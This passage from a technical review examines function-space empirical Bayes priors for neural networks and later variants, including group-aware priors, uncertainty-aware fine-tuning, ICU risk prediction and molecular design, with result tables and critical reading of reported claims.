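At each training step, the program draws a batch of labelled training data and a batch of context points, which need no labels. It passes the context points through the fixed feature extractor to build $K$. It then passes both batches through the network being trained, computes the usual loss on the labelled batch and the penalty on the context batch, and updates the weights to reduce the sum. The main extra setting to tune, compared with PS-MAP, is $\tau_f$. The team searched for the variance $1/\tau_f$ between $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^4$, which suggests they had little idea in advance how strong the penalty should be.

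Drawing a new batch of context points at every step needs some justification. $K$ links every context point to every other, so the penalty for a large context set does not split into a sum over batches. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, $K$ would have 2.5 billion entries. The team therefore treats the context set as random too, with its own distribution $p(\hat x)$. They also replace the single setting of the weights with a Gaussian distribution $q(\theta)$, as in variational inference, and maximize

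$$\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(y_D\mid x_D,\theta)\big]-\frac{\tau_f}{2}\,\mathbb E_{q,\hat x}\Big[\sum_k f_k^\top K^{-1}f_k\Big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The penalty is now an average over small context sets, so a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. The last term is the usual divergence between distributions over weights. In the experiments, the team used one draw of the weights and one context batch per step.

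### The 2023 results

The main experiments in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* use a ResNet-18, with KMNIST as the context set for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10. The figures are averages over five runs. The selective prediction score is the area under the curve of accuracy as the model declines more cases. For AUROC, the unfamiliar images are MNIST digits for FashionMNIST, according to the results table, and SVHN house numbers for CIFAR-10.

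| Training data | Method | Accuracy | Selective prediction | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | PS-MAP | 93.8% | 98.9% | 3.6% | 94.9% |
| FashionMNIST | FS-VI | 94.1% | 98.4% | 2.6% | 98.0% |
| FashionMNIST | FS-EB | 94.1% | 98.8% | 1.8% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | PS-MAP | 94.9% | 99.3% | 3.0% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | FS-VI | 92.9% | 98.0% | 4.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | FS-EB | 95.1% | 99.4% | 2.1% | 99.4% |

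FS-EB met its goal on these benchmarks. It did not lose accuracy, whereas FS-VI lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it had the lowest calibration error and the best detection on both datasets. Selective prediction hardly changed, and on FashionMNIST it was slightly worse than with ordinary training, although the paper's text reports an improvement on both datasets.

The calibration gain on CIFAR-10 looks solid, since the ECE stayed between 1.4% and 2.1% when the team used 32, 64 or 128 context points per step. On FashionMNIST, the same experiment gave an ECE of 4.1% or 4.2%, which is worse than PS-MAP's 3.6% and more than twice the 1.8% in the main results. With three quarters of the FashionMNIST training data, FS-EB was again slightly worse calibrated than PS-MAP (4.4% against 4.2%). Different settings, perhaps of the penalty strength, probably explain why these results are worse than the main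 ones. If so, the halving of the calibration error on FashionMNIST depends on careful tuning.

FS-EB helped most when labelled data were scarce. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, its accuracy was 78.3% against 72.7% for PS-MAP, its ECE was 11.1% against 19.7%, and its detection AUROC was 95.9% against 66.2%. Its accuracy lead shrank to half a percentage point with a quarter of the data, and PS-MAP led by half a point with half the data. The detection advantage remained large, at 99.9% against 85.9% with half the data. This pattern makes sense because a prior should matter most when there is little evidence to override it. However, FS-EB also used thousands of unlabelled CIFAR-100 images and PS-MAP did not, so some of the gain may come from those images rather than the form of the prior.

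When the team started from networks already trained on ImageNet, both methods reached 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but FS-EB cut the ECE from 3.2% to 1.3% and raised the AUROC from 96.3% to 98.9%. The gains were smaller on three practical tasks with a ResNet-50. The ECE fell from 12.8% to 11.3% on retina photographs, from 1.8% to 1.6% on melanoma images and from 10.9% to 9.0% on diseased cassava leaves. Accuracy was half a point lower on the retina photographs, 0.4 points higher on melanoma and unchanged on cassava. These three comparisons have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

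### How much depends on the context points

Cinquin and colleagues advise choosing context points that cover the inputs a model might plausibly receive in deployment. They list the usual sources as random points from a bounded region, the training data and additional datasets. The FS-EB team compared their related datasets with the training images and with corrupted copies of those images, neither of which requires a second dataset.

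| Context points | FashionMNIST ECE | FashionMNIST AUROC | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 4.2% | 97.6% | 1.7% | 92.1% |
| Corrupted training images | 4.1% | 97.7% | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| Related dataset | 1.8% | 99.9% | 2.1% | 99.4% |

With plain training images as context, detection on CIFAR-10 fell to 92.1%, slightly below PS-MAP's 93.0%, though calibration remained good. This is expected, because the penalty then discourages confidence on the same images where the labels encourage it. That can correct overconfidence, but it gives the network no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

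Corrupting the images solved the problem on CIFAR-10, where detection was even better than with CIFAR-100. This is encouraging because anyone can blur or distort their own data. But on FashionMNIST, corruption made almost no difference to detection, so it can't always replace a well-chosen second dataset.

The abstract of *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* calls the detection of unfamiliar classes "near-perfect". For FashionMNIST, it is unclear which unfamiliar images the team used, because the text says KMNIST characters but the results table lists MNIST digits. KMNIST was also the context set, the images on which the team trained the network to be unsure. If the text is right, the 99.9% result doesn't measure how well the network detects unfamiliar data.

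The table is probably right, since Hao and Kuruoglu found similar figures for MNIST when they trained small convolutional networks on FashionMNIST with KMNIST as context. FS-EB distinguished clothing from MNIST digits with an AUROC of 99.6%, compared with 78.4% for PS-MAP. For NotMNIST letters, the figures were 97.0% and 69.5%. However, the handwriting in KMNIST gave FS-EB the same advantage it gave FS-VI.

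In *Function-Space Empirical Bayes Regularisation with Large Vision–Language Model Priors*, Hao, Tang and colleagues (2026) show how much the handwriting helped. They used the same small architecture but drew FS-EB's context points from the training batches instead. The AUROC fell to 83.8% for digits and 76.7% for letters, which is still better than PS-MAP but removes most of the advantage. To remedy this, they generate context points with an image model.

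CIFAR-10 is a better test of the near-perfect claim, because CIFAR-100 contains animals, vehicles and household objects, which do not look much like house numbers. The outside evidence is less favourable here, since the penalty apparently did not improve detection in Hao and Kuruoglu's experiments, which again used CIFAR-100 as context. FS-EB scored 82.5% at detecting SVHN images, and PS-MAP scored 82.7%. PS-MAP's results varied widely between runs, but ordinary variational inference over the weights was more stable and scored 82.6%.

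FS-EB was also badly calibrated on CIFAR-10 in their tests, with an ECE of 0.085 against 0.023 for PS-MAP. The penalty probably did not cause this, because variational inference without it had almost the same ECE (0.083) and accuracy (75% against 74%). Both were far less accurate than the ResNet-18, which reached 95%. The network in these tests had only six convolutional layers and may have been too weak to transfer what it learned from CIFAR-100 to house numbers. The 99.4% result from 2023 does not seem to hold across architectures.

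### Shifted data, ensembles and running time

The abstract also reports improved generalization under covariate shift. The team tested this on CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions that included blur, noise and pixelation, at five levels of severity. FS-EB and PS-MAP had similar accuracy, but FS-EB was better at selective prediction, which depends on identifying misclassified images, on several of the corruptions.

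On CIFAR-10.1, the newer set of similar photographs, FS-EB had lower accuracy than PS-MAP (86.8% against 88.0%) and a slightly lower selective prediction score (97.2% against 97.5%), but a better ECE (4.0% against 7.6%). The evidence therefore supports the claim that FS-EB gives better-calibrated confidence under covariate shift, but not that it makes better predictions.

Combining FS-EB with deep ensembles improved accuracy but worsened calibration. Averaging several FS-EB networks raised the ECE from 1.8% to 3.7% on FashionMNIST and from 2.1% to 3.0% on CIFAR-10, whereas averaging ordinary networks lowered it from 3.6% to 1.6% and from 3.0% to 0.7%. Accuracy also rose for ordinary networks, and by more than for FS-EB on CIFAR-10. The team suspects that the stronger prior makes the networks too alike, which would hurt because ensembles benefit from members that make different mistakes. Another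 possible reason is that averaging tends to lower confidence, which helps overconfident networks but can go too far with networks that are already less confident.

The claim of "minimal computational overhead compared to standard regularization techniques" is hard to reconcile with the team's timings. On FashionMNIST, a gradient step took 129 milliseconds with FS-EB and 40 with PS-MAP. On CIFAR-10, a step took 137 milliseconds with FS-EB and 55 with PS-MAP, and a full pass through the training data took 61 seconds and 21 seconds. FS-EB is fast only compared with other function-space methods, such as FS-VI, which needed 319 milliseconds per step on FashionMNIST and 389 on CIFAR-10. Hao and Kuruoglu also found FS-EB slower than PS-MAP, taking about 1.5 times as long per pass on FashionMNIST and about three times as long on CIFAR-10.

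Training one FS-EB network therefore takes about as long as training three ordinary ones, whose predictions could be averaged, though all three would have to run on every input. In the 2023 tests, ensembles of ordinary networks were more accurate than a single FS-EB network and better calibrated on both datasets. But they were much worse at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 94.9% against 99.9% on FashionMNIST and 95.7% against 99.4% on CIFAR-10.

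## Later priors for rare groups, fine-tuned models and scarce data

FS-EB builds its prior from an imagined observation that every output at the context points is zero. Rudner and his co-authors have since used the same method with different observations and context points.

### Group-aware priors

A classifier can be accurate on average and still fail on a small group. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, a common task is to predict whether someone is blond. Non-blond women make up 44% of the data, non-blond men 41%, blond women 14% and blond men 1%. Since almost all the blond people in the photographs are women, a network can lower its training loss by treating signs of gender as evidence about hair. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 95.3% but only 46.9% on its worst group.

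Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, address this with group-aware priors (GAP). Their imagined observation is a yes-or-no event, $\hat z=1$, meaning that the network is robust across groups. Its probability is

$$\hat p(\hat z=1\mid\theta)=\exp\big(-\lambda\,\mathbb E[c(\hat x,\hat y,\theta)]\big),$$

where $c$ is a cost that is never negative and the average runs over labelled context points. With $\lambda=1$, an average cost of 0.1 gives a probability of 90%, and a cost of 2 gives 14%. The modeller pretends that the event occurred. Taking the negative logarithm gives $\lambda\,\mathbb E[c]$, which joins the training loss and weight decay as a third term. Any cost and any distribution of context points will define a prior this way, though a poorly chosen cost gives a poor prior.

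The cost in *Mind the GAP* is the ordinary classification loss $\ell$, measured after moving the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$c=\ell\Big(\hat y,\,f\big(\hat x;\,\theta+\rho\,\tfrac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\big)\Big),\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\hat y,f(\hat x;\theta)).$$

For small $\rho$ this is approximately $\ell+\rho\lVert g\rVert$, so the penalty favors weights that fit the context examples and lie where the loss is not steep. The worst-case perturbation comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a 2021 method for finding flat minima. It is used here because a low loss on a few rare examples may not carry over to new ones. L-MAP also perturbs the weights, but it does so randomly and penalizes changes in predictions.

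The context points come from a small set of examples with both class and group labels. Training draws rare groups more often, and an exponent $\gamma$ controls how much. At $\gamma=1$ every group has the same total weight, and larger values give rare groups more weight than common ones. For CelebA the team used $\gamma=1.5$, which, with the proportions above, would make blond men about 64% of the context examples instead of 1%.

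The team first fine-tuned pre-trained networks in the standard way, without group labels, then trained them again with the new penalty, updating either all the layers or only the last one. The group labels came from the validation sets, which hold about 10% of the data in CelebA and Waterbirds and 20% in MultiNLI. Waterbirds consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with 95% of the birds in their usual surroundings. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, and contradictions are more common in training examples that contain words such as "never".

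The table gives each method's accuracy on its worst group, with standard errors where available. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on group-balanced data. Spread Spurious Attribute trains an extra model to predict missing group labels. GroupDRO directly minimizes the highest loss among the groups.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
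| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 ± 1.0% | 46.9 ± 1.3% | 65.9 ± 0.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation set | 92.9 ± 0.1% | 88.3 ± 0.5% | 74.7 ± 0.3% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation set | 89.0 ± 0.3% | 89.8 ± 0.8% | 76.6 ± 0.4% |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| GAP, last layer | Validation set | 93.2 ± 0.2% | 90.2 ± 0.3% | 74.3 ± 0.2% |
| GAP, all layers | Validation set | 93.8 ± 0.1% | 90.2 ± 0.3% | 77.8 ± 0.6% |

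GAP has the highest score on all three datasets, but only its lead on Waterbirds is clearly larger than the errors. Its leads of 0.4 points on CelebA and 0.1 on MultiNLI are within the errors. Matching GroupDRO on MultiNLI is still useful, because GroupDRO needs group labels for the whole training set. The gain over ordinary training is very large, but average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.3% to 91.5%.

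On CelebA, removing the perturbation lowered the worst-group accuracy of last-layer retraining from 90.2% to 83.2%, but raised average accuracy from 91.7% to 94.1%. On the other two datasets, removing it lowered worst-group accuracy by half a percentage point or less.

This prior is much closer to extra training data than the FS-EB prior is. FS-EB needs only unlabelled context points, whereas GAP fits real labels. Without the perturbation, GAP's penalty is just the training loss on a second, reweighted dataset. Someone also has to know in advance which groups matter and label examples of them. The Bayesian derivation does show how to combine such a penalty with other priors. Rudner and colleagues suggest that inferring a full posterior could also improve uncertainty estimates, but their experiments measured only accuracy.

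### Fine-tuned models and hospital records

Most practitioners now take a network that someone else has trained on a very large dataset and fine-tune it for their own task. This usually improves accuracy, but the model can still be badly calibrated and fail to detect unfamiliar kinds of input. In *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*, Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025) return to the original aim of FS-EB for this setting. Their prior gives high density to weights that make the network uncertain on inputs meaningfully different from the data, and they fit a distribution over the weights by variational inference. They report significant improvements in calibration, selective prediction and the detection of unfamiliar classes in both image and text classification. This agrees with the earlier FS-EB results on networks pre-trained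 on ImageNet.

In *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Deterioration Risk Prediction with Multimodal Data*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026) apply such a prior to predicting whether a patient will die in hospital, using the first 48 hours of intensive-care records and a chest X-ray. Their method, MedCertAIn, starts from trained networks and continues training with a penalty that pulls the output at context points towards zero, which here means a predicted risk of 50%.

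The team built the context set from the 4,485 training patients, without asking doctors to mark difficult cases. They corrupted every patient's data, for example by adding noise to the records, reversing them in time, or blurring and inverting the X-rays. They also added 862 real pairs in which the record and the X-ray seemed to disagree. They found these with a separate network trained to give matching records and X-rays similar representations, selecting the pairs whose representations were least alike.

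In the results below, AUROC measures how well the predicted risk separates patients who died from those who survived. The selective score is the AUROC on the patients who remain after those with the most uncertain predictions are referred to a clinician, averaged over referral rates from 0% to 99%. MedFuse is the same network with ordinary training.

| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|
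| MedFuse | 81.9% | 65.9% |
| Variational inference, standard Gaussian prior | 82.0% | 71.1% |
| MedCertAIn, mismatched pairs only | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| MedCertAIn, corrupted data only | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| MedCertAIn, both | 83.5% | 85.7% |

The comparison with the standard Gaussian prior is the most informative, because both models use variational inference and differ mainly in the prior. The new prior raised the selective score by almost 15 points. Most of the gain came from using corrupted data as context points, which are also the easiest kind to make. Corrupted data had also been enough for FS-EB on CIFAR-10, though not on FashionMNIST.

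MedFuse's selective score is far below its ordinary one, so referring patients with uncertain predictions made it worse at ranking the rest. One likely reason is that deaths are much rarer than survivals. If a model's predictions are most uncertain for high-risk patients, those patients are referred first, and most of the remaining deaths are among patients it confidently rated as low risk. MedCertAIn largely avoids this problem, but referral only raises its score from 83.5% to 85.7%.

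That gain also depends on the patient's age. For patients over 60, MedCertAIn's AUROC was 83.2% and its selective score was 86.3%. For those aged 18 to 45, its AUROC was 82.4% but its selective score was only 72.3%, and the selective score was also lower than the AUROC for those between 45 and 60. MedCertAIn still did better than MedFuse in every age group, but a hospital that relied on MedCertAIn's referrals would be left with less reliable rankings for younger patients.

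The prior also did little for calibration, which Lechuga López and colleagues describe as similar across the models. With X-rays alone, it didn't improve selective prediction (56.7% against 56.9% for MedFuse). All the data came from the MIMIC collection, and the team note that other hospitals may differ. They took their corruptions from earlier machine learning work, and suggest that future versions should imitate the faults found in real clinical data.

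### Molecules unlike the training set

These priors suit drug discovery because chemists usually want predictions about molecules unlike the ones they have tested. Labeling a molecule requires laboratory work, but databases list millions of untested molecules that can serve as context points.

*Drug Discovery under Covariate Shift with Domain-Informed Prior Distributions over Functions* (Klarner, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) introduced Q-SAVI for this problem. Q-SAVI extends FS-VI with a prior that encourages high uncertainty in unexplored regions of chemical space. The team sampled two million drug-like molecules as context points from ZINC, a database of commercially available compounds.

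In some public screening data, up to 95% of the apparent hits are false positives from molecules that interfere with the measurement. A network can score well on such data by learning to recognize the interfering structures. For their test data, the team therefore reprocessed a high-quality search for antimalarial drugs, leaving 849 active and 7,301 inactive molecules.

They then divided the molecules into training and test sets in four ways. Random splits put close relatives of the training molecules in the test set. Scaffold splits keep molecules with the same core structure together, but two nearly identical molecules can have different cores. Weight splits put molecules of different weights in the two sets. Spectral splits, the hardest, group molecules by similarity to make the two sets as different as possible.

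The table gives each method's AUROC, which measures how well it ranked active molecules above inactive ones. ECFP and RDKit are two ways of encoding a molecule's structure as a list of numbers. The baselines include deep ensembles, random forests and graph networks pre-trained on large chemical databases.

| Split | Q-SAVI, ECFP | Best competitor, ECFP | Q-SAVI, RDKit | Best competitor, RDKit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
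| Spectral | 60.6% | 58.9% | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Molecular weight | 65.0% | 64.4% | 64.3% | 63.2% |
| Scaffold | 65.7% | 70.0% | 70.1% | 70.0% |
| Random | 70.8% | 72.0% | 68.1% | 71.3% |

Q-SAVI did best where the test molecules differed most from the training molecules, and usually lost to other methods where they were similar. One would hope for this from a prior about unfamiliar inputs, but it gives chemists working with compounds similar to known ones little reason to use Q-SAVI. An AUROC of about 60% is not far above guessing, although Klarner and colleagues call the gains substantial. On the spectral split, Q-SAVI's Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) was no better than the best competitor's.

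The team also tested Q-SAVI on pharmaceutical data from Merck, in which the test molecules came later than the training molecules. They chose the three most shifted of fifteen datasets. Merck had hidden the molecular structures, so they could not use ZINC as context and used the other twelve datasets instead. Q-SAVI had the lowest error on all three, though on NK1 the differences were about the size of the standard errors. On HIVPROT with one encoding, its mean squared error was 0.682, compared with 0.768 for an ordinary network. With the other encoding, it was 0.664, compared with 0.714 for the best competitor, a linear model.

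Klarner, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Guided Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Molecular and Protein Design*, extend the idea from judging molecules to generating them. A diffusion model produces a molecule by gradually removing noise, and a second network, the guidance model, steers it towards a desired property. If the guidance model is overconfident about unfamiliar molecules, it steers towards false positives. To counter this, they train the guidance model with a penalty of the same form as the one in FS-EB, with a similarity matrix built from the features of a randomly initialized network. At context points, the penalty pulls the predicted property towards the average training label and the predicted variance towards a high value, which suits regression better than FS-EB's target of zero. Klarner and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed standard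 guidance on small molecules, materials and proteins, with no extra computation during generation.

### Generated context points

For some problems, a modeller can write a prior over functions by hand. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses a network that outputs the rate at which a ship's state changes, and a solver computes the ship's path from that rate. The prior is a Gaussian process over the rates of change at a fixed set of points, with a kernel that favors smooth motion. This prior supplements the usual one on the network's weights.

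This is rarely possible with images, and FS-EB relies instead on context points and features. Hao and colleagues object that these are hard to find when data are scarce, as in medicine, and that is when a prior should help most. Good features usually require a large related dataset for pre-training, and good context points require relevant unlabelled images. Their method, VLM-FS-EB, gets both the features and the context points from vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text.

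The user supplies a few training images and a written request, such as "more variety in the same style". One model describes the images and writes a detailed prompt, and an image generator makes new pictures from it. The team generated 9,000 pictures for each dataset and used them without checking or labelling. A frozen embedding model then turns each picture into 1,152 numbers, which replace the features in FS-EB's similarity matrix. The penalty is otherwise the same, but the team trained with Monte Carlo dropout.

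They tested the method with small convolutional networks on full and reduced training sets. In the CIFAR-10 results below, AUROC measures how well each method detects SVHN house numbers.

| Method | Accuracy, all data | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, 25% of data | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-FS-EB | 83.7% | 9.0% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 11.4% | 79.9% |
| FS-EB | 75.7% | 10.2% | 81.9% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 72.1% |
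| Monte Carlo dropout | 81.6% | 8.8% | 81.3% | 70.5% | 7.5% | 73.6% |
| PS-MAP | 73.0% | 3.8% | 79.5% | 57.8% | 6.9% | 74.6% |

The new method beats FS-EB by 8 points of accuracy with all the data and by almost 17 with a quarter of it. Much of this probably comes from dropout, which on its own beats FS-EB by 6 and 12 points respectively. The generated images and new features add 2 to 4 points of accuracy and 4 to 6 points of AUROC over dropout alone. This gain is still worthwhile, and it is larger when data are scarce, as expected from the argument for the method.

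Calibration is the method's main weakness, even though its purpose is to provide reliable uncertainty estimates. With a quarter of the CIFAR-10 data, it had the worst ECE of the six methods tested, while ordinary variational inference over the weights had the best, at 1.9%. On the full MNIST dataset, the method's ECE was 1.4%, compared with 0.3% for PS-MAP.

The generated images and the embeddings both contribute, since replacing either one lowered the AUROC for house numbers on CIFAR-10. It fell from 85.6% to 80.9% when the team took the context points from the training images instead, and to 79.8% when they took the features from an untrained network.

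On FashionMNIST, generated images were a poor substitute for a well-chosen real dataset. VLM-FS-EB detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 85.3% and NotMNIST letters with 86.7%, whereas FS-EB with KMNIST as context reached at least 97% on both in Hao and Kuruoglu's experiments. Images made to resemble clothing apparently provide little information about digits or letters, though few users could choose a context set as apt as KMNIST. The method also relies on the enormous datasets used to train the vision-language models, which Hao and colleagues leave out when they say that it needs no external data beyond the training samples.

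In the medical test, the team trained networks on PathMNIST, which contains images of tissue, and tested whether they could detect images of blood cells. With 15% of the training data, VLM-FS-EB had an AUROC of 99.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points over ten runs, and the next best method had 83.7%. With all the training data, its AUROC fell to 87.6% and the standard deviation rose to 10.5 points. Its lead over ordinary variational inference, which had 84.0%, was therefore much smaller than the variation between runs. It is unclear why more data made detection both worse and less stable.
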